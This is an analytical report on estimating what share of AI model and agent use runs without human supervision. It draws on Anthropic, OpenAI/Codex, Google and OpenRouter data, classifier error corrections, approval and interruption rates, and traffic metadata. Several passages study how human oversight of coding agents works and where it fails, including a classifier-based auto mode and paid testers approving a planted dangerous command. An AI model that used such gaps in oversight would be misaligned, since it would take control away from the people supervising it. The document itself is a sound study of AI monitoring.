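The automation shares of 45% for Claude.ai in November 2025 and roughly 12% for Google both come largely from people typing into chat or search products. Definitions could explain most of the difference. Anthropic's figure includes 13 points from feedback loops, a category Google doesn't have, so Google's scheme might count a user who keeps pasting in error messages under drafting or review. Without feedback loops, Anthropic's figure falls to the 32% of conversations that were directive.

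Most directive conversations in Anthropic's first paper asked for writing or other content, and Google would count many such requests as partial drafting. If half of the directive conversations were drafts that needed substantial editing, only 16% would remain, which is close to Google's figure. The two companies could therefore be observing similar behaviour, although the one-half share is a guess and the samples differ, since Anthropic's includes personal use and coursework.

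The measured share of automated use depends about as much on the product as on the definition. In the same week and with the same five patterns, Anthropic found 45% automation on Claude.ai and about 75% on its API. Some of the gap comes from labelling single pairs of prompt and response, but software that sends requests in bulk must account for much of it.

Differences between users look smaller. In February 2026, 38.1% of conversations by people who had joined Claude in the previous six months were directive, compared with 29.4% for longer-standing users, according to *Anthropic Economic Index report 5*. Nearly half of all conversations would have to shift from one group to the other to move the overall directive share by four points. In Anthropic's 2026 survey of its users, the automated share of sessions was 7.3 points lower for women than for men after accounting for occupation. Google's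 users may differ from Anthropic's in ways that these comparisons don't capture, but only a very large difference would produce a gap of 33 points.

Google could test this with little effort, because Handa and colleagues published their labelling prompt in full. It could apply the prompt to a fresh sample of Gemini conversations and report the five totals. Any remaining gap with Claude.ai would come from the products, the users or the models doing the labelling. Anthropic could likewise apply Google's intent categories to Claude.ai conversations.

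### Asking about supervision directly

Agreement on these categories still wouldn't reveal the share of use that is fully automated. That share is presumably close to zero on chat products, whether the published automation figure is 12% or 45%. It could be large on the API, but it can't be determined from either company's labels. To measure it, a provider would have to ask a different question about each record, such as whether the output will take effect before a person sees it, and allow "unknown" as an answer. Clio could classify records this way, and Anthropic has since asked a similar question about its agents' tool calls.

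The labels would also have to be more accurate than they are now. When Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand, they judged that Claude had chosen the best pattern in 90.7% of them. All 150 came from users who had submitted feedback, because Anthropic's privacy policy allows researchers to read those conversations, and such users may not be typical. Accuracy of about 90% is adequate when each group contains close to half of all conversations, because errors in the two directions largely cancel out, but it is not adequate for measuring something rare.

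Suppose that a classifier catches 90% of fully automated uses and wrongly flags 5% of supervised ones. If the true share is 1%, the measured share will be

0.90 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% ≈ 5.9%,

or nearly six times too high. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for this:

true share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

The correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. With a measured share of 5.9%, a false-alarm rate of 4% instead of 5% would raise the corrected estimate from about 1% to 2.2%. Anthropic's check gives only overall accuracy, and 150 conversations are too few to estimate either rate precisely. A provider would need to hand-check several thousand records for which it could independently confirm whether a person supervised the work, for instance by comparing them with a customer's approval logs.

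## Measuring supervision of agents from tool calls and sessions

For its February 2026 study of agents, Anthropic had Claude judge whether a person was involved in each of 998,481 tool calls. This comes closer to measuring full automation than labeling whole conversations does, because those labels record what a user delegated. The calls came from thousands of customers of the company's public API. Anthropic can't link these calls into sessions, so Claude judged each one from its context, including the customer's standing instructions to the model and the conversation so far. The study also used data from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish, but that is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming.

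### What the tool calls show

Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be in the loop "in some way" in 73% of calls, and 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's phrase is broader than this report's definition of "human in the loop", since a person can steer an agent without approving each of its actions.

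These percentages overlap. If 27% of calls had no apparent human and only 20% had no apparent safeguard, then at least 7% had a safeguard but no human. For example, an agent might be able to read a customer database but not change it. About 8,000 calls in the sample were irreversible actions, but the totals don't show how many of those had no person involved. For anyone worried about harm, that number would be more useful than any of the totals.

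Human involvement was less common on harder tasks. Claude identified it in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Both explanations are plausible, but the gap could also come partly from errors in the labels.

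### Correcting for people who were not there

Anthropic checked the labels by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved. But it sometimes labeled a call as involving a human when it didn't, because many transcripts contain text from someone who is not taking part. For example, a program may send a user's message to the model to check it for abuse. So at most 73% of the calls visibly involved a human, and the share that didn't is probably higher than 27%.

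How far the true share exceeds 0.27 depends on *s*, the fraction of automated calls that Claude labelled as automated. If Claude never gave that label to a call that involved a person, the true share is 0.27 ÷ *s*.

| Fraction of automated calls caught (*s*) | True automated share |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 54% |

Anthropic's footnotes describe the error loosely. According to one, Claude "sometimes" identifies humans who were absent, and according to another, it "often" overestimates human involvement. The first wording might suggest 0.9 and the second 0.5, which leaves a range of 24 points.

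To allow for errors in both directions, an analyst can use the same correction as for conversations. Statisticians usually write it in terms of sensitivity, which is the detection rate (*s* above), and specificity, which is 1 minus the false-alarm rate:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as classifiers. If the classifier had a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.98, the measured 27% would be corrected to 0.25 ÷ 0.68, or about 37%. About 95% of the "no human" labels would then be right, which still fits Anthropic's "nearly always".

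The correction works badly for a poor classifier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.8, the correction would change 27% to 35%, but if the specificity were 0.78, the corrected figure would be 28%.

Sampling more tool calls wouldn't help much, because the random error is already tiny. The error in *s* depends instead on how many calls people check by hand. If reviewers check 100 calls they know to be automated and find that Claude labelled 70 correctly, the 95% interval for *s* runs from about 0.61 to 0.79, which puts the true share between 34% and 44%. With 1,000 checked calls and the same success rate, the range would narrow to between 37% and 40%.

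The checked calls also have to resemble the traffic being measured. Anthropic says privacy constraints prevent it from inspecting the underlying data by hand, and that it validated the labels against internal data where possible. Agents used by its own staff may be easier or harder to label than agents used by a bank. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on content moderation, shows that the correction gives misleading results when a classifier's errors depend on the kind of case and the checked sample has a different mix of cases from the data being measured.

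The same problem affects the comparison between simple and complex tasks. Claude found no human in 13% of calls on simple tasks and 33% on complex ones. If it caught 70% of automated calls in both groups, the true shares would be 19% and 47%. But Claude may miss more automated calls on simple tasks such as checking a user's message for abuse, where it may mistake the message's author for someone supervising the call. If it caught only 40% of automated calls on simple tasks and 95% on complex ones, the shares would be 33% and 35%, and the gap would almost disappear. Claude could instead miss more automated calls on complex tasks, since a long job may begin with a request from someone who left hours ago. If it caught 90% on simple tasks and 50% on complex ones, the shares would be 14% and 66%.

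Anthropic let Claude answer "not inferable" or "other", and the 27% left after subtracting the 73% may include some of those answers. If so, treating all of the 27% as automated would overstate the starting figure. Offering these options is still a good idea. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), which gives guidance to outside researchers, warns that Claude will judge every conversation if required to, even when the text gives it little to go on.

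### Review after the tool call

The corrections above only raise the estimate, but counting human review outside the API, which Anthropic can't observe, would lower it. Nearly half of the tool calls in the sample were for software engineering, where an agent may edit files for an hour unattended and an engineer may then review the changes before they go into the product. Claude could correctly find no human involved in any of the calls from that hour and still miss the engineer's review.

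If *h* is the fraction of apparently automated calls whose effects wait for such a review, the fully automated share is

(0.27 ÷ *s*) × (1 − *h*).

With *s* at 0.7, the share is 39% if people review nothing later, 19% if they review half, and 8% if they review four fifths. Only calls whose effects actually wait should count towards *h*.

The 27% is therefore not a minimum for fully automated use, and it is even less reliable as a minimum for the share of deployments that run without review. Two very active customers out of 100 could make all the calls that involve no person. Then 2% of deployments would run without review, or none if both customers had staff checking the results.

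### What whole sessions add

In Claude Code, Anthropic can measure how long the agent works between human inputs, how often users approve every action in advance, how often they interrupt, and how often the agent stops to ask a question. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, and the figures in the table cover only Claude Code.

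| Measure | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| Turn length at the 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes in January 2026 | 55 minutes |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% for new users, 9% for experienced ones | 3.5–5.2% |
| Agent stops to ask a question | More often than users interrupt | 3.0–3.2% of turns |

**Turn duration.** Anthropic drew attention to the longest turns because the median had barely moved. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling back slightly. It can also change for reasons unrelated to supervision. For example, Anthropic sells a mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast. If the model spent all of a 45-minute turn writing, this mode could shorten the turn to 18 minutes with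 no change in supervision. Conversely, Jellyfish Research found an agent that ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process.

*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), from the AI evaluator METR, points out that when one agent starts another, it may write a message that looks in the log like something a person typed. An analyst who counted such messages as human input would wrongly split one long unattended run into several short turns. The METR post found no obvious cases among 100 messages from its most advanced user, so the problem was probably small in that data, but it should grow as more agents manage other agents.

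Jellyfish tried to measure supervision within turns by the share of each turn during which the person was active. It classed 83% of the longest turns as having low supervision, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile of length. But a turn ends when the person gives new input, so a long turn is bound to contain little human activity. An hour-long turn in which someone silently read every line would presumably count as low supervision too.

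Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets Claude Code run without any manual approval, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, so some of the increase may come from users discovering the settings.

Full auto-approval has since become a much less useful measure of supervision. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode", in which a classifier checks actions in place of the user, the default for new sessions on several plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Data spanning that change could show a jump in auto-approval even if users were watching as much as before. The measure also misses partial auto-approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed some commands to run without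 a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Manual approval is weak evidence of review. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, though that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of those commands are probably safe. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, and people probably take more care when they could lose something. Still, an analyst who counts every approval as supervision will underestimate the fully automated share, perhaps by a lot.

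An interruption shows that a person was present at that moment, so it is better evidence of supervision than a setting is. It doesn't show that the person was checking the agent's decisions. Of the interruptions Anthropic analysed, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, but 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. A session without interruptions is harder to interpret, because the record looks the same whether the user was satisfied or away.

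Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This reflects the agent's behaviour more than supervision. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, while 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches. Product features such as a planning mode also affect how often it asks. Anthropic found that Claude asked more often than users interrupted, but Baumann and colleagues, also studying Claude Code, found the opposite. The volunteers in the Baumann study may be unusually attentive, or the two teams may have counted questions differently.

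### Do experienced users watch instead of approving?

Experienced users auto-approve more and also interrupt more. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they oversee the agent, from approving each action to letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If that's right, much of the auto-approved use has a human on the loop and isn't fully automated.

The averages don't establish that experienced users interrupt agents in auto-approved sessions, because the auto-approvals and the interruptions may come from different sessions. Suppose these users auto-approve everything in 40% of sessions, never interrupt those sessions, and interrupt 15% of turns in the rest. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall interruption rate is 0.6 × 15% = 9%, which matches Anthropic's figure. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the interruption rate for auto-approved sessions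 alone.

Interruptions may rise even if users object no more often than before. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, and so has less need to interrupt. Users refuse 3% of prompts, so someone who saw three prompts per turn would refuse at least one in about 9% of turns (1 − 0.97³). If Anthropic doesn't count refusals as interruptions, switching to auto-approval would turn some of these refusals into interruptions and raise the interruption rate without users paying more attention. Another possibility, which Anthropic mentions, is that experienced users take on harder tasks that need more human input.

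Some evidence suggests that people check agents in other ways. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they seem to scrutinise the decisions they think are worth their time. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The rate was similar in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. Those users were clearly reading something, but they responded after the turn had ended, when any commands had already run.

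Interviews also suggest that prompts and interruptions capture only part of how developers oversee agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the task, and continue while they verify its output. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites four forms of oversight from earlier interviews: control set in advance, planning together, monitoring in real time and review afterwards. Under the definition used here, setting limits in advance doesn't make a later action supervised, so a developer may feel in control of an agent whose individual actions are all fully automated.

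Watching an agent and approving its actions may also draw on the same limited attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for future work, that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt it review approval requests less closely. It also proposes that review gets worse as requests accumulate, which fits the results from the paid testers.

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), also measures who makes the decisions, using about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which commands to run. A prompt led to about 12 actions when the user seemed expert in the task and about five when the user seemed a novice. This is evidence that experts give the agent more latitude, but it is unknown whether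 they were watching those actions.

On balance, Anthropic's interpretation is believable for people sitting at a terminal with one agent, but much less convincing for people who have started several.

### Long tasks and parallel agents in Codex

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's data on Codex, the company's agent for coding and other office work, to measure how many users run several agents at once. It counts agents as concurrent if their turns overlap for more than 30 seconds. In the week before 11 June 2026, 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of users with business accounts never ran two agents at once, compared with 10.7% of OpenAI's own staff. Among the staff, 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point that week.

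The heaviest 1% of Codex users at OpenAI had about 71 hours or more of agent work running in a day, while the median employee had 2.5 hours. Someone watching one agent at a time for ten hours could have seen at most 14% of those 71 hours. People can glance between several screens, and the runtime includes pauses of up to 30 minutes between responses. Even so, this is the closest the Codex data come to showing missing supervision, because one person could not plausibly follow that much work closely.

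In December 2025, 2.1% of the study's sampled individual users sent Codex at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. By May 2026, the figure was 25.6%. The eight hours is the time a person would need, so these figures don't show that people leave agents alone for a working day, though they have been read that way. The percentages are also shares of users rather than tasks, so some of the increase could come from people using Codex more often. If one request in 200 is that long, a user who sends 20 requests in a month has about a 10% chance of sending at least one, and a user who sends 60 has a 26% chance.

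The length is also a model's estimate. GPT-5 mini read requests from a 0.1% sample of individual users who had let OpenAI train on their data. Johnston and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and its estimates had a 0.65 correlation with the average time of the five fastest solvers. That suggests it can tell easy problems from hard ones, but self-contained puzzles are a poor test of whether it can recognise a day's work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact".

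Even a perfect estimate of how long the work would take a person doesn't measure how closely the user supervised the agent. The agent might finish a long task in 20 minutes while the user watches throughout, or the user might correct the result several times. Johnston and colleagues found that the first turn in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work, which suggests that people start with a broad request and then refine it. Conversely, a program that sorts email all night without supervision would never appear among the long tasks, because sorting each email takes a person only a few seconds.

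Token shares have a similar limitation. Codex accounted for 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's staff generated across Codex and ChatGPT, compared with 63.3% for business users and 16.5% for individual users. Fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, so a small group generated that 16.5%. The shares show only which product generated the text. They are an imprecise measure even of agent use, because 39.7% of Codex turns in the same week used no external tool, while 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used one.

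### Sessions that no person is typing into

Anthropic's figures for turn length, auto-approval and interruptions all come from interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. But a script can also start a coding agent with nobody at the keyboard. Johnston and colleagues left turns started by scripts out of their runtime figures, and Baumann and colleagues removed data that appeared to come from bots. These exclusions make sense for studying how people work with agents, but they remove the sessions most likely to be fully automated. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic described the non-interactive use it had excluded as "a substantial share of activity".

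That share could matter more than anything the interactive sessions reveal. Suppose that 30% of a product's sessions are non-interactive and all run without supervision, and that 10% of the interactive ones do too. The fully automated share is then

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 37%.

If the rate among interactive sessions were 5% instead, the total would fall only to 33.5%. If the non-interactive share were 15%, the total would fall to 23.5%.

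Outside researchers have begun to get access to this kind of data, but not yet to sessions from business and API customers, which matter most here. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which METR used its own questions to analyse about 250,000 Claude Code conversations and study how much time agents save. The pilot excluded business and API customers, and Anthropic notes that labelling errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Measuring the share of non-interactive sessions requires no such labelling. Anthropic left these sessions out of its own analysis, so it can evidently identify them and could publish their number and the tokens they used. A survey of the customers who run them could then establish how often someone reviews the results before they take effect.

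## Inferring automation from traffic patterns

A company that cannot read its customers' requests still knows when each one arrived, how long it was and whether the model called a tool. These metadata give some indication of whether a person, an agent or a timer sent the requests. They also cover customers whose text nobody keeps. Zhang (2026) reports in *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* that accounts requiring zero data retention now make up 22% of spending on OpenRouter, up from 9% a year earlier. But metadata describe how software behaves, so they can miss a supervisor who watches for an hour without sending anything.

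### Five signals

The table shows the traffic patterns an analyst would expect from a person typing into a chat window, an agent that someone is watching, and a scheduled job that starts with nobody present.

| Signal | Person typing | Supervised agent | Scheduled job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between requests | Irregular, often most of a minute | A few seconds, with pauses while someone reads or approves | Steady, or starting at a fixed time |
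| Tool calls | Few | Many | Many if the job runs an agent, often none otherwise |
| Request length | Short, growing slowly | Long, growing at every step | Nearly constant if each request handles one item |
| Nights and weekends | Falls | Falls | Flat, or concentrated at night |
| Parallel requests | Usually one at a time | Short bursts | Many at once until the queue is empty |

An unsupervised agent's traffic would look like a supervised agent's without the pauses for approval. This difference is small and hard to interpret, because an agent also pauses while waiting for a slow test to finish, and a user who has switched off approvals may still be watching.

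The time between requests can be misleading, especially when several people share an API key. In October 2026, the median gap on OpenRouter was 47 seconds for keys classed as human and 8.5 seconds for keys classed as agentic. If 100 employees share one key and each sends a request every 47 seconds, the key sends one about every half second, which is faster than most agents. A program that checks a mailbox every ten minutes, on the other hand, sends requests less often than most people. Regularity is a better clue than speed, since people rarely send requests at exact intervals. Similarly, Akamai's *Identifying agentic automation* found that website visitors who click one link and leave can look like agents even though they are people.

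Tool calls identify agents fairly well but are a poor measure of automation. Chat products use tools too, for example to search the web, and in OpenAI's data about a fifth of ChatGPT turns did so. A fully automated process may use none. Suppose a program sends the text of an invoice to a model, gets back the word "valid" and pays the supplier. Ordinary code makes the payment, so the metadata show a short request with no tool call. The analyst also has to choose whether to count all requests that offer the model a tool or only those in which it uses one. For one model family on OpenRouter, about 55% of requests offered tools and 46% of replies ended in a tool call, according to SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage*.

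An agent's requests grow at every step because each one includes the text of the earlier steps. If the first request has 10,000 tokens and each step adds 1,500, the first 100 requests average about 84,000 tokens. A job of 200 requests would use nearly four times as many tokens in total as a job of 100. But a person who pastes in a long contract also sends a long request, and a nightly job that sorts emails sends short ones. The change in length over a series of requests is therefore more informative than the length of any single request.

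Agents often split work into requests that run at the same time. tianpan.co's *Agent Traffic Is Not Human Traffic* (2026), an engineer's guide to designing APIs, recommends a separate limit for such bursts. People sharing a key also produce parallel requests, so this signal is most useful when the analyst knows that one person owns the account. If that person has 30 long jobs running at once, they are unlikely to be supervising all of them closely. A single job with no parallel requests could easily be unsupervised too, for example if it runs while its owner is asleep.

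### Nights and weekends

Anthropic's June 2026 report shows how closely AI use can follow people's schedules. Personal use rises from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and business correspondence peaks slightly at 10–11 a.m. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as high on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th.

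Anthropic found a similar weekend rise in personal use in Claude Code and in its API traffic, though from a lower level. In Claude Code, backend architecture and API debugging were among the tasks that fell most at weekends, while gaming was among those that rose most. A process running entirely on timers would not show this pattern, so people's schedules affect at least part of the traffic that comes from software.

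These figures give each type's share of conversations, so they don't show how much total traffic changes at weekends. Suppose a weekday has 100 conversations, 35 of them personal, and half of Saturday's conversations are personal. If people have the same number of personal conversations on both days, other use falls from 65 to 35, or by 46%. If they have 50% more personal conversations on Saturday, other use falls by only 19%. If other use doesn't fall, personal use must rise by 86%.

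An analyst with hourly or daily totals could go further. Suppose that traffic with a person present falls by a fraction *d* at weekends, that unattended traffic stays flat, and that total traffic falls by *D*. The unattended share of weekday traffic is then

1 − *D* ÷ *d*.

If total traffic falls by 28% and attended traffic by 70%, the unattended share is 60%. If attended traffic falls by only 50%, the share is 44%. An analyst could estimate *d*, the fall in attended traffic, from a chat product, where a person types nearly every request, but people may not use agents at the same times as they chat.

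The assumption behind the formula does not always hold, because a weekend dip in traffic suggests that people are present somewhere, but not necessarily that they are supervising. An airline's chatbot gets fewer questions at 4 a.m. because its customers are asleep, even though no employee checks its answers at any hour. Traffic from an automated job that pays invoices only on working days also dips at weekends, with nobody involved. In both cases the formula gives too low a figure for full automation.

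Traffic that stays level day and night can still come from people. Hospitals and support centres work in shifts, and a company with offices in Manila, Warsaw and Chicago may have someone at work at any hour. Anthropic found that work-related use on nights and weekends shifts towards tasks from higher-paid occupations, which include programming, so a coding agent running at midnight may have a programmer watching it. Treating all night-time traffic as unattended would overestimate automation.

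Local time matters here, but routers often lack it. OpenRouter's first large study assigned traffic to regions by the customer's billing address, but an enterprise account can combine offices in several regions under one address. The study also aggregated its data by week in Coordinated Universal Time, which hides any difference between weekdays and weekends.

### How OpenRouter classifies keys

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* is the largest published attempt to separate agents from people by metadata. It covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests from December 2025 to November 2026. Stripe, the payments company that bought OpenRouter in November, published an account of the findings on 8 December, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026).

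OpenRouter gives each API key a monthly score from 0 to 1, based on seven weighted signals. The four it names are how often the key calls tools, the time between its requests, the number of turns per request and the average number of tools it offers the model. OpenRouter classifies keys that score 0.5 or more as agentic, those below 0.25 as human and the rest as mixed. This rule produced the 79% agentic share of tokens for November 2026.

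The labels describe how a key behaves, not whether a person is supervising it. OpenRouter warns that a person "could be closely supervising an agentic key". A programmer who reads every line that a coding agent writes will still have a key with many tool calls, short gaps and long conversations, so the score can't distinguish supervised agents from unsupervised ones.

The human class may contain fully automated use. For example, a nightly job might send 50,000 customer reviews to a model, one per request, and store the labels that come back. It would offer the model no tools, make no tool calls and have no long conversations. Only the short gaps between requests would look like an agent's. OpenRouter hasn't published the weights, but if all seven signals counted equally, matching just one would give the job a score of about 0.14, and its key would be classed as human.

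In October, agentic keys averaged 112 turns per conversation, compared with six for human keys. (OpenRouter's "turns" probably include every exchange between the agent and the model, not just those that start with human input.) Agentic keys used a tool in 80% of requests, and human keys in 1%. These differences are weak evidence that the classifier works, because OpenRouter used tool calls and the number of turns to sort the keys. Better evidence would be a sample of keys whose owners had described how they use them.

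Scoring whole keys adds another error. If a firm uses one key for both its staff's chat tool and an overnight agent, all of its traffic gets the same label. A small change in the firm's behaviour could raise the score from 0.49 to 0.51 and move all of its tokens into the agentic class.

*Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot reproduce the classification without the weights. It adds that agents sometimes repeat a failed step many times, which uses tokens without getting any work done. It also attributes about 20% of agentic tokens in August to a single application, Hermes Agent. That figure may be far too high, since the commentary's weekly total for agents and people combined is less than a third of its weekly total for the platform, which suggests a confusion between daily and weekly data. If one application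 did account for a fifth of agentic tokens, updating it could noticeably change the platform's agentic share.

### From tokens to requests

Anyone who has the token share and the average request sizes can estimate the share of requests. If agentic keys use a fraction *T* of tokens, with *A* tokens per request, and human keys use the rest, with *H* tokens per request, then

agentic share of requests = (*T* ÷ *A*) ÷ (*T* ÷ *A* + (1 − *T*) ÷ *H*).

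With *T* at 0.79, *A* at 86,200 and *H* at 3,500, the result is about 13%. This figure combines November's token share with October's request sizes. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) gives a token share of 0.76 for October, which lowers the result for that month to about 11%.

The estimate is far from OpenRouter's own count for November, which is 21%, probably mainly because the formula allows for two classes and OpenRouter has three. If 21% of requests carried 79% of tokens, the average agentic request was about 14 times as long as the average of the rest. In October, it was 24 times as long as the average human request. Mixed keys must therefore send longer requests than human keys, and the formula wrongly counts their tokens as many short human requests.

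The mixed class's share of traffic can be roughly estimated. In the week of 23 November, agentic keys used 8.3 times as many tokens as human keys. If that ratio held all month, human keys used about 9.5% of tokens and mixed keys about 11.5%. At October's request sizes, human keys would have sent about 62% of requests and mixed keys about 17%, with about 16,000 tokens per mixed request. These request shares are sensitive to the ratio. With a ratio of 7 for the whole month, human keys would have sent about 74% of requests and mixed keys only 5%.

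This makes errors in the human class matter a lot. If a fifth of the requests from human keys came from unattended bulk jobs like the one that labels reviews, those jobs would account for 12–15% of all requests, which is more than half the number sent by all agentic keys. They would account for only around 2% of tokens. An analyst measuring the fully automated share of requests should therefore check the human keys at least as carefully as the agentic ones.

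Longer requests also account for some of the rise in the agentic token share. In December 2025, the average agentic request was 11 times as long as the average human one. If all keys are classed as either agentic or human, the agentic keys' 19% of tokens that month corresponds to about 2% of requests. If agentic keys had reached 13% of requests by November without their requests getting longer relative to human ones, they would have used about 63% of tokens, not 79%. So most of the increase probably came from more agentic requests, but a good part came from agents rereading more text.

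By November, 91% of the tokens agents sent came from a cache, meaning that the provider had already processed them and could reuse the result at a lower price. Zhang reports that agentic keys sent 94 tokens for every one they received, while human keys sent about eight. At those ratios, an agentic request of 86,200 tokens produces about 900 tokens of output, and a human request of 3,500 produces about 390. Agentic keys would then have received between 26% and 41% of all output tokens, depending on how closely the mixed keys resembled the human ones. Their share of spending was 54%, because they paid $0.12 per million tokens in the week of 9 November, while human keys paid $0.41.

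### What the earlier study measured

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), OpenRouter's first study, examined more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from the year to November 2025. It also relied on metadata, including the time, size and model of each request, whether it called a tool, and whether the customer streamed or cancelled the reply. Streaming, which delivers text as the model writes it, is convenient for a reader, and a cancellation may mean that somebody was watching and stopped the model. Both are possible signs of a person, but software can also stream replies that nobody reads or cancel slow requests automatically.

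The study didn't sort keys into people and agents. It followed several trends that its authors associated with agents:

- The share of tokens going through reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, rose from almost nothing in early 2025 to more than half.
- The average input grew from around 1,500 tokens per request to more than 6,000.
- The average output grew from about 150 tokens to 400.
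- A growing share of tokens came from requests that ended in a tool call.

Aubakirova and colleagues concluded from these trends that the median request was now part of an agent-like loop. But for the same period, the later classifier attributes only 8% of tokens to agentic keys in October 2025 and 19% in December, and their share of requests must have been much smaller. The later figures are more convincing on this point. An average can quadruple because a minority of requests become very long, and Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming requests, which often exceeded 20,000 input tokens, drove most of the growth. People also use reasoning models for ordinary questions, so a rise in their use is weak evidence of agent use.

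The results of the two studies therefore can't be combined into one series. The monthly shares from the later classifier are a better basis for a trend, but they are reliable only if OpenRouter applied the same weights throughout and the signals indicated the same kind of use in both years. For example, if ordinary chat products began calling tools more often, some keys used by people would have moved towards the agentic class.

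### Who uses a router

OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers. In December 2025 it served more than five million of them and had just begun to process over a trillion tokens a day. Aubakirova and Midha (2025) note in *State of AI* that OpenAI's API alone had averaged about 8.6 trillion a day that October. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, has estimated that its traffic makes up roughly 1% of the world's use of AI models and that about half of that traffic comes from the United States. Because OpenRouter's customers chose a service built for people who write software, they may be an unusual group despite their geographical spread, which SaaStr cites as a reason to treat the data as a fair proxy for global trends.

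OpenRouter's figures don't include people using the ChatGPT or Gemini apps on their phones. A person reads the replies in most of that use, so its absence makes the agentic share on OpenRouter higher than the share across all AI use. Large companies often have contracts with a model developer or a cloud service, and the figures exclude that use too. For example, they would not include an insurer whose claims agent calls Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, or a bank that processes documents in bulk under a contract with OpenAI. In Sacra's *Augusto Marietti, CEO of Kong, on the end of tokenmaxxing*, Marietti distinguishes OpenRouter from the gateways that large firms run behind their own firewalls, and from the Cloudflare and Vercel services that startups use. Kong sells gateway software, so he has a commercial reason to stress the differences, but his account fits what the suppliers offer.

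Small open-weight models are also under-represented, because they are the models people most often run on their own machines. Aubakirova and colleagues found that small models' share on OpenRouter fell, but warned that their use might have grown elsewhere. The missing chat users raise OpenRouter's agentic share, while the missing bulk processing could lower its share of unattended work. Nobody has measured either group well enough to tell which error is larger, and OpenRouter's own records can't settle the question because they cover only about 1% of the traffic.

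## Evidence from websites, surveys, program code and incident reports

Analysts without access to a provider's or router's records can still count the agents that visit websites, survey the people who build and use agents, read the code that runs them, or collect incident reports. Most of this evidence shows that an agent was used, but not whether anyone supervised it.

### Agents as website visitors

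Companies that protect websites from fraud try to identify which visitors are AI agents. One of them, HUMAN Security, publishes monthly figures. According to the August edition of its *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), the company identifies agents by their behaviour, by the user-agent string (the text a browser sends to identify itself), and through integrations with publishers where available.

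Rijo (2026), in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, reports that in October 59% of agent requests came from Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September, and about 30% came from three OpenAI products. October's total was 2.6 times September's and about eight times August's.

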